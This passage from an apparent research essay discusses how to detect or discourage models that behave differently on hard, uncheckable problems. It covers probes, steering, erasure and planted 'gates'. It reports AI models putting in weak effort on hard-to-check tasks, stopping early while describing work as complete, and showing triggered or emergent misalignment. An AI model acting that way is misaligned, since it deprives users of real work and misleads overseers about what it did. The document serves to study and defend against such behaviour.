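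The step may also be small, because its height at the threshold is $k \times e$ and $e$ is low where markers have only just begun to make mistakes. In the contest example, a typical marker errs on 20% of the problems rated 0.5 and 50% of those rated 0.8. If a rule switched to the marker's answers just above the label boundary, the model's accuracy would barely drop at first, then fall gradually as the marker's mistakes became more common. A gradual decline is good evidence against a gate that makes the model bluff or stay silent, but weaker evidence against one that makes it imitate a marker.

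Where accuracy drops is another clue, and the ten-bin design is well suited to locating the drop. If a model acquired its gate in pretraining, the threshold should stay in the same place whichever easy bin the researchers train on. If the model instead adapts to its training questions, accuracy should drop at a similar distance from each training bin. In the published results, the best transfer moves with the training bin, which favours adaptation. A gate that forms during fine-tuning just above the hardest training problem would move with the training bin too, but it would not explain why transfer also weakens towards easier problems.

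### Models that err on cue

None of these studies used a model that was known to follow a gated rule. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight models with up to 12 billion parameters on 12 sets of questions, where each question had two possible answers. The training labels were correct when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, but had a systematic mistake when the name "Bob" appeared. For addition problems, for example, the "Bob" labels marked a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

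The researchers then tested whether the truth was still readable from the activations when a model gave Bob's answers. They fitted linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. The best method reached an average AUROC of 0.79. Probes fitted to Bob's answers scored 0.53 against the truth on his hard questions, and probes fitted to correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The probes trained on easy questions recovered about 75% of the difference between these two scores. On two of the question sets, the two scores were too close for the percentage to mean much. On the others, recovery ranged from 92% for questions about which hemisphere a city is in to 40% for a set of science questions.

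The probe's training and test data reasonably imitate those under a difficulty-conditioned rule, because the probe was fitted only on easy examples with a truthful model and tested only on hard examples with an untruthful one. If the models had stopped representing the truth whenever they gave a false answer, the probes would have failed.

The models themselves were less like the ones that worry us, because their mistakes were triggered by the name "Bob", not by difficulty. Fine-tuning also included correct answers to hard questions in Alice's prompts, so it favored continuing to compute those answers. Training only on easy labels doesn't favor this, and after enough of it a model might stop computing the answers that a probe is supposed to find.

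The choice of layer also mattered. Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while some on later layers tracked the answer the model was about to output. The true answer and the model's output are the same on Alice's easy questions, so a developer could not tell from those questions which kind of probe she had. As a rule of thumb, Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where the probe's advantage over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's.

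### Features more prominent than truth

Probes trained on easy labels do less well when the prompt contains a distracting feature. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested several methods that learn from easy labels or no labels, including the probe they had fitted on comparisons between numbers. Each method had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school-level word problem to which the researchers had added such a feature. In one version, a professor in the prompt endorsed the answer of one of the solutions, chosen at random.

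The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy depends on how prominent a feature is inside the model. On a collection of political statements, nearly every method tracked whether a statement was left-wing better than whether it was true, even when the prompt asked about truth. The only exceptions were combinations of many probes that the researchers built from the main directions of variation in the activations.

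They did not test difficulty, and it would not have worked as a distraction in the same way. A professor's endorsement picks out one of the two solutions, so a method can follow it instead of the truth, but the problem's difficulty is the same for both solutions. These failures resemble those of an evaluator simulator more than those of a difficulty-conditioned rule, but they do show that labels on an easy task may not specify which property a method should track on the next one.

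The closest thing to a test of difficulty mixed word problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores and reserve extreme scores for the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues measured the share of total variance in scores that came from variance within the mathematics. The share is 50% if a method scores both kinds of statement alike, and approaches 100% if it gives every opinion the same middling score. No method trained on easy labels or without labels reached 60%, which means their scores were about as extreme for the opinions as for the mathematics. Some of these methods nevertheless separated correct from incorrect mathematics with an AUROC above 0.8.

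In a much more favourable result, the probe trained on number comparisons also distinguished malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model. Methods that learned without labels reached at most 0.75 when nearly all their training examples were safe. On an 8-billion-parameter model, however, the number-comparison probe scored only 0.67. A developer with no labelled examples of malicious commands could not have known which result to expect.

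### Beyond the last known answer

All of these tests need problems with known answers. Mallen and colleagues explain that researchers would have no correct answers to check against in a field where experts themselves struggle. They therefore use questions that experts can answer, but allow the training method to use only labels that less capable people could have supplied. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to questions for which almost no amount of human effort produces a reliable label, such as unsolved problems in science.

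A difficulty-conditioned rule passes every test of easy-to-hard transfer if its threshold lies above the hardest problem with a known answer. Suppose trusted training labels end at difficulty 0.4 and a developer can get enough expert answers to test the model up to 0.8. Of 16 evenly spaced thresholds, nine or ten lie above 0.4, and three or four of those also lie above 0.8. If the tests would have caught every such rule with a threshold below 0.8 and found none, the odds of a difficulty-conditioned rule fall to between a third and two fifths of their previous value. This evidence is useful, but it amounts to less than two bits, far less than the existing penalty for the rule's extra length.

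How much a staged test can show depends on where the threshold comes from. If fine-tuning tends to place it just above the hardest labelled problem, researchers can detect it by withholding labels for college questions, training on school questions and looking for a drop in performance between the two. The favourable results are then evidence against gates in general. But a model could also learn from pretraining what people can check in practice, and its threshold could depend on that instead. Withholding the college labels would not move this threshold, so it would stay beyond the range of the test. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody can check the answers, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

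### Weak effort on work that is hard to check

People who use models for difficult open-ended work see some of what these tests leave out. In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that models "barely try at all on very hard-to-check tasks", mainly conceptual work and writing. On other large or difficult tasks, he often found that they skipped the trickier parts, stopped early and described the work as complete. Most of this evidence comes from his own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually demanding projects.

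The pattern resembles a rule that treats tasks differently depending on how hard they are to check, but the comparison needed to identify such a rule is missing here. Greenblatt's tasks differed in length, subject and familiarity as well as in how easy they were to check, and he says it is often unclear how much of a given failure comes from poor alignment and how much from limited ability.

He attributes the overselling mainly to reinforcement learning in which graders rewarded good-looking work on tasks they could not check properly. He expects the weak effort to have "partly separate causes", though he considers the two problems related. If he is right about the graders, these models are a poor test of training on easy labels alone, because their training also included hard tasks with flawed rewards, which can directly favour the wrong rule.

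Several explanations of the weak effort don't involve a gate. The models may be worse at conceptual work, where even a serious attempt can read like bluffing. Reinforcement learning is easiest on tasks that a program can score, so the models may have had far less practice on other tasks. Or they may produce what looks like success on every task, which takes less work when a tidy summary is enough.

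A still simpler explanation for stopping early is that training may have penalised long answers or cut them off at a limit. A model could then learn to finish early on any long task, and hard tasks would suffer most because they take longer. Redwood Research notes in its essay that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it reached its context limit, the most text it can take in at once. Opus 4.6 has a limit of a million tokens instead of 200,000, and it tended to stop after roughly 500,000 to 700,000.

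## Ways to test for or discourage a difficulty-conditioned rule

Weak effort on hard tasks has several possible causes, and watching a model work rarely reveals which one is responsible. A developer can learn more by getting a few trusted answers to hard problems, or by testing how well training on easier problems carries over to harder ones whose answers are already known. She can also try to make a difficulty-conditioned rule harder for the model to learn, or change the model's internal representation of difficulty and see whether its answers change.

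### A few trusted hard labels

Suppose experts answer $n$ problems drawn at random from all the hard problems the developer cares about. A rule that errs on a fraction $e$ of hard problems matches all $n$ answers with probability

$$(1-e)^n \le \exp(-en).$$

If the developer holds back the answers and tests one finished model, 47 answers are enough to catch a rule that errs on a tenth of hard problems, with a 1% risk of missing it. The number needed does not depend on the length of the rule.

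Length matters if the answers go into training, because training can then settle on whichever faulty rule happens to fit them. The developer has to exclude all the faulty rules at once. By Kraft's inequality, at most $2^B$ rules have descriptions within $B$ bits of the uniform rule's. The chance that any faulty one among them fits every label is at most $2^B \exp(-en)$. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk $d$ gives

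$$n = \frac{B \ln 2 + \ln(1/d)}{e}.$$

The table uses a risk of 1% and the illustrative lengths from the earlier count of bits.

| Extra bits, $B$ | Labels needed if the rule errs on half of hard problems | Labels needed if it errs on a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 58 | 289 |
| 219 | 313 | 1,565 |
| 2,019 | 2,809 | 14,041 |
| 16,403 | 22,749 | 113,743 |

A difficulty-conditioned rule with a short description is more plausible but also easier to exclude, because few rules are that short. When the error rate is a tenth, each extra bit of description doubles the number of possible rules but adds about seven labels to the number needed to exclude them. The guarantee covers only rules that can be described in at most $B$ bits, so if a developer sets $B$ to 35, it doesn't cover a gate that takes 200.

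The bound also assumes that the model matches every label, but real models get some hard problems wrong for lack of skill. If the developer accepts any rule whose error rate in the sample is at most $e/2$, then by a similar argument the developer needs eight times as many labels, or 2,310 in the case that needed 289. Mistakes in the answer key also count toward this limit.

The more serious weakness is the random sample. If experts can answer problems only up to a difficulty of 0.8 and the gate switches at 0.85, the rule matches every label, however many the developer buys. A sample that reaches just past the threshold is not much better. If 5% of the labelled problems lie above it and markers err on half of those, $e$ is 0.025 and the developer needs 1,155 labels. Experts also tend to answer the problems they have methods for, so the answered problems are not a random sample of hard ones.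 Training on the new labels may only move the threshold up, much as training on tasks from 2026 left a model's performance on tasks from 2027 unchanged.

### Staged checks

When no labels exist at the difficulty level that matters, a developer can test whether a training method generalizes between easier levels. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives the example of physics problems that people can evaluate at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. The developer trains a model on level 1 and tests it on level 2. Success is some evidence that the same method would also generalize from level 2 to level 3.

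A run of successes is worth less than it seems. Suppose each step up has the same unknown chance of failure, and every value of that chance is equally likely at the start. After $m$ successes, the chance that the next step fails is

$$\frac{1}{m+2},$$

or 1 in 12 after ten successes. Even this figure assumes that the next step resembles the earlier ones. It doesn't in one important respect, since somebody could check the answers at every earlier level.

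Carlsmith acknowledges that the method does not work on models that systematically manipulate the evidence about how they will generalize. A commenter on the essay objected that it can also fail on other models, because at levels 1 and 2 a training method that produces good alignment research is hard to distinguish from one that produces research people think is good. The second kind of training method would pass both levels and fail at level 3. The commenter expected models trained to judge alignment research to learn what looks good to people.

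The scope of the objection depends on whose judgement the model has learned to predict. In the contest, expert answers at difficulty 0.5 expose a model that imitates a typical marker, but not one that imitates the experts. Staged checks can therefore catch a model that imitates weaker evaluators, but a model that imitates the best available evaluator passes every stage until that evaluator starts to make mistakes. A model with a gate also passes every stage if the gate's threshold is above the difficulty of the last one.

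In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate with experiments and formal methods, and proposes doing a great deal of it first so that it can help with the more conceptual work. When a program checks a proof, a faulty proof cannot pass just by looking convincing. Doing this research first extends the range in which trusted labels exist, but the last step still goes beyond that range. His *Giving AIs safe motivations* lists the accuracy of evaluation among the difficulties in ensuring safe behaviour in situations where nobody can run a test.

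The same weakness affects plans to automate alignment research in stages, where AI agents gather the evidence that each new generation of agents is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such a plan could go badly wrong even if developers have confirmed that the agents are not pursuing a hidden objective.

### Erasing difficulty during training

The developer can also try to take away the gate's input. If $w$ is the difficulty direction, scaled to length 1, the simplest way is to subtract each activation list's component along it:

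$$z' = z - w\,(w^{T}z).$$

A linear probe may still find difficulty along other directions, since many activations vary with it. *LEACE* (2023) derives a more thorough correction. For a problem with difficulty rating $d$, one version is

$$z' = z - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,d)}{\mathrm{Var}(d)}\,(d - \bar d),$$

where $\bar d$ is the average rating. If an activation rises by 2 for each unit of difficulty, the correction lowers it by 0.6 on a problem rated 0.3 above average. No activation is then correlated with difficulty, and this is the smallest change that achieves it. This version needs a rating for every problem, but the main method learns its correction from rated problems and then applies it to unrated ones. For hard problems without ratings, it has to extrapolate.

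Nobody seems to have erased difficulty during fine-tuning, so the nearest evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad advice starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model process identical answers, before any fine-tuning, under instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and took the main directions in which the activations differed. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

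The effect depended on when and where Nadaf removed the directions. Removing them only after fine-tuning, while the model was generating answers, reduced misalignment by 36%. Blocking weight updates along them during training had no effect. Editing the finished model's weights didn't last, since about 97% of the structure formed again inside the space he had cleared. These results suggest that erasing difficulty might keep a model from learning a gate during fine-tuning but would do less about one it had already acquired in pretraining.

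As a side effect, the removal stopped the fine-tuned model from giving the bad advice it was trained to give, and adherence fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice may be part of the disposition he removed. He could not tell whether the model was no longer misaligned or could no longer represent a bad character.

Penalising selected features did less damage. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, chose 20 sparse autoencoder features that could both induce and repair misalignment in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then fine-tuned the model with a penalty for strengthening them. Averaged over six kinds of bad advice, misalignment fell by 93%, while adherence to the trained task fell by about 4% and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random features did not work.

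But misalignment gradually returned with longer training. It returned even with all the layers after the penalised one frozen, so the later layers could not be the only cause. A new search found other features in the penalised layer that could also steer the behaviour, and adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower.

Rerouting should be less of a problem for the developer with difficulty than it was with bad advice. Every example of bad advice rewarded the models for finding another route, whereas correct labels on easy problems give almost no reward for any gate. The concern is greater if the training set also contains hard problems with systematic errors.

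Results from other settings are also less favourable to removing a concept during fine-tuning (concept ablation). *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to teach a model a wanted trait without an unwanted one that appears in the same examples. Concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one than the best methods, averaged over nine setups, although the uncertainty was large and the ranking varied across setups.

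### Other routes to the same gate

A gate can use a nonlinear difficulty signal that a linear probe would miss. Suppose one activation is near zero on every easy problem and is either 3 or −3, equally often, on hard ones. Its average is about zero in both groups, so a linear probe finds nothing, but a gate can switch whenever the value is far from zero. A language model's nonlinear layers could compute this. To address the problem, *MANCE* (2026) also removes two directions in which the spread of activations differs most between groups, then searches for any remaining nonlinear signal.

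Wording is a simpler route. If 100 features could each rank problems well enough for a gate, erasing one of them leaves 99, and the description length of the whole family rises by only

$$\log_2\frac{100}{99} \approx 0.014 \text{ bits}.$$

To make a difficulty-conditioned rule take ten more bits to specify, the developer would have to remove all but about one in a thousand of the features the rule could use. She would soon have to remove vocabulary and subject, which the model needs to solve the problems.

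Erasure can harm useful behaviour long before that. Let $u$ be a direction of length 1 that the model uses to decide when to decline a question, and let $\rho = u^{T}w$ measure its overlap with the difficulty direction. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives the length that remains after the simple subtraction as

$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

Erasure leaves the useful signal $u$ with 80% of its length when the overlap is 0.6, and 44% when it is 0.9. A different linear correction can preserve $u$ exactly, but it has to amplify some other activations, by a factor of 2.3 when the overlap is 0.9. It is not yet known how much human difficulty overlaps with the signals behind abstaining or longer reasoning, so a developer should measure those behaviours before and after any erasure.

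Training a model not to rely on a feature, without erasing the feature, can make a rule that depends on it easier to implement. In six of Mendelson and Belinkov's seven comparisons of training methods, the models that resisted a shortcut better also made it easier for a probe to extract, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. The seventh correlation was −0.26. Each comparison covered only six to eight models, but the shortcut also became easier to extract when they increased the strength of a single method in steps. These methods adjust how much the model learns from each example and don't directly alter its activations. A developer who penalised answers for varying with difficulty might likewise end up with a clearer difficulty signal, so she should test again after training how easily a probe can extract it.

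### Changing the difficulty reading in a trained model

Steering a finished model along its difficulty direction can directly test for a gate. The table shows how many of 100 answers would be correct in the contest example, where the threshold is 0.7, if steering changed only the reading of difficulty.

| Rule and problems | Reading unchanged | Reading lowered below 0.7 | Reading raised above 0.7 |
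|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty-conditioned rule, rated 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Difficulty-conditioned rule, rated 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Difficulty-conditioned rule, rated 0.8 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Uniform rule, rated 0.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Evaluator simulator, rated 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Steering hard problems towards easy reveals the gate, because half of the answers at 0.8 change. The developer can notice this without knowing the right answers, so the method works on problems that nobody can mark, which is a big advantage over buying labels or testing in stages. Steering easy problems towards hard reveals nothing here, because the marker's answers to easy problems are correct. The method also cannot detect an evaluator simulator, which has no gate to switch.

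Steering can change a model's answer by changing how long it reasons, so a changed answer is not enough to show a difficulty-conditioned rule. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that steering towards confidence shortened responses by 8% to 20%. One model's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting until the model had written 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the lost accuracy but shortened responses less. To separate the effect of length, the developer can force the same number of reasoning tokens with and without steering. If the answers change only when the length does, the model's use of difficulty is compatible with the uniform rule.

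Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, ran the best-controlled test of a difficulty direction so far. They steered a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model along this direction, by up to three standard deviations either way, while it worked on programming problems. Its average reasoning length stayed between about 38,000 and 41,000 tokens, as it did when they steered along a random direction or one at right angles to the difficulty direction. They also measured how directly the activations moved from start to finish. Harder problems produced more direct paths after adjustment for length, but steering did not consistently change this relation.

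This is evidence that the direction did not control reasoning length in that model. It is weaker evidence about gates, because the experiment measured length and the shape of the path, not whether the answers changed. The ratings also came from the results of 32 models and correlated with the human-based contest ratings at only 0.55.

Lee and colleagues steered individual attention heads that respond differently to easy and hard problems. They compared the effect on output length with the effect of steering random heads and heads with similarly strong activations. They found that the direction of the effect varied between models.

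### Controls for the intervention

The correctness test in *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) is a good template for testing a difficulty direction. The paper fitted a correctness direction on 200 questions, then steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model along it on 617 others. Moving from one end of the steering range to the other changed accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, compared with −0.8 for a random direction and −0.3 for one at right angles to the fitted direction. The fitted direction also had a larger effect than the controls in five more models.

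The developer should compare the difficulty direction with many random directions of the same length. If the difficulty direction were no different from 99 random ones, it would have a 1% chance of changing more answers than all of them. This is a fairly weak test, because the model may make little use of most random directions. Comparing it with directions for subject, vocabulary and expected answer length would be stricter, and would help to show whether the effect comes from difficulty or from something correlated with it.

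She should also run each problem several times under every condition to learn how often answers change without steering. If steering corrects 20 answers and spoils 20 others, net accuracy stays the same. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) therefore counts improved and worsened problems separately, and also tracks whether the marking program can still read the answers.

The strength of steering also matters, because a shift much larger than the normal difference between easy and hard problems might disrupt the model in ways unrelated to difficulty. Within the normal range, if the model has a gate, its answers to problems rated 0.75 should change after a small shift towards easy, and its answers to problems rated 0.95 only after a larger one. There is no reason to expect a general disturbance to change answers in that order.

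If steering changes nothing, the developer may have steered at the wrong layer, or the gate may depend on wording rather than difficulty. A negative result is hard to interpret until she knows how often the test detects a gate that exists.

### A planted gate

A researcher can test this by deliberately training a model to switch to a harmless second behaviour on hard problems. For example, the model could write its final answer in digits when a contest problem has a difficulty rating below 0.7, and in words when the rating is 0.7 or higher. Both forms are correct, so this gate does no damage, and a simple program can detect it.

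Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, explain how to check whether a model has learned a conditional rule. They trained models to give a biased answer to medical questions when a trigger was present, such as the patient being a woman. They then compared how often the models gave the biased answer on questions with the trigger and on similar questions without it. Both rates are needed because a model that always gives the biased answer would also have a high rate with the trigger. Their training data for each bias contained 1,500 questions with the trigger and 500 without it, and they found that including the questions without it helped the models learn the condition.

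Removing difficulty from a question is harder than removing a patient's sex. The developer could write pairs of problems that share a subject and most of their words but differ in difficulty, such as one solvable by listing cases and another that needs a general argument. If the planted gate distinguishes the problems in each pair, it responds to more than vocabulary.

Suppose the trained model writes its answer in words on 90% of hard problems and 5% of easy ones. Suppose also that steering hard problems towards easy lowers the first rate to 30%, while steering in random directions leaves it near 90%. The intervention has removed 60 of the 85 percentage points between the two rates, or 71% of the gate's effect. The rest presumably depends on wording or something else. As a check, the developer could train a second model to write its answer in words on geometry problems, whatever their difficulty.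 Steering along the difficulty direction should barely affect that model.

To test erasure with the same set-up, the developer would train the gate again with the difficulty direction removed and count how many examples the model needs to reach the same two rates. If it needs no more than before, erasing the direction has not made the gate harder to learn.

The planted gate should leave the model otherwise normal, or the results may not apply to models that developers would use. Wang and colleagues found that training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers preserved medical accuracy better than ordinary fine-tuning. They also scaled down the weight changes after training. For one model, keeping 80% of the change left the rate of biased answers about the same, but keeping 60% or less lowered it below their minimum. As they scaled the change down, medical accuracy recovered from 82% of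 the original model's level to 97%.

A gate trained on clear examples from both sides of its threshold is probably easier to find than one that arose by accident. The unwanted condition may also be something nobody thought to test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that looked safe after common remedies for emergent misalignment but misbehaved when the prompt contained triggers that the researchers found hard to predict. In a more realistic trial, the developer would continue a model's pretraining on text whose writers solve easy problems correctly and make typical mistakes on hard ones, then fine-tune the model only on labels for easy problems and check whether steering can still reveal the gate.
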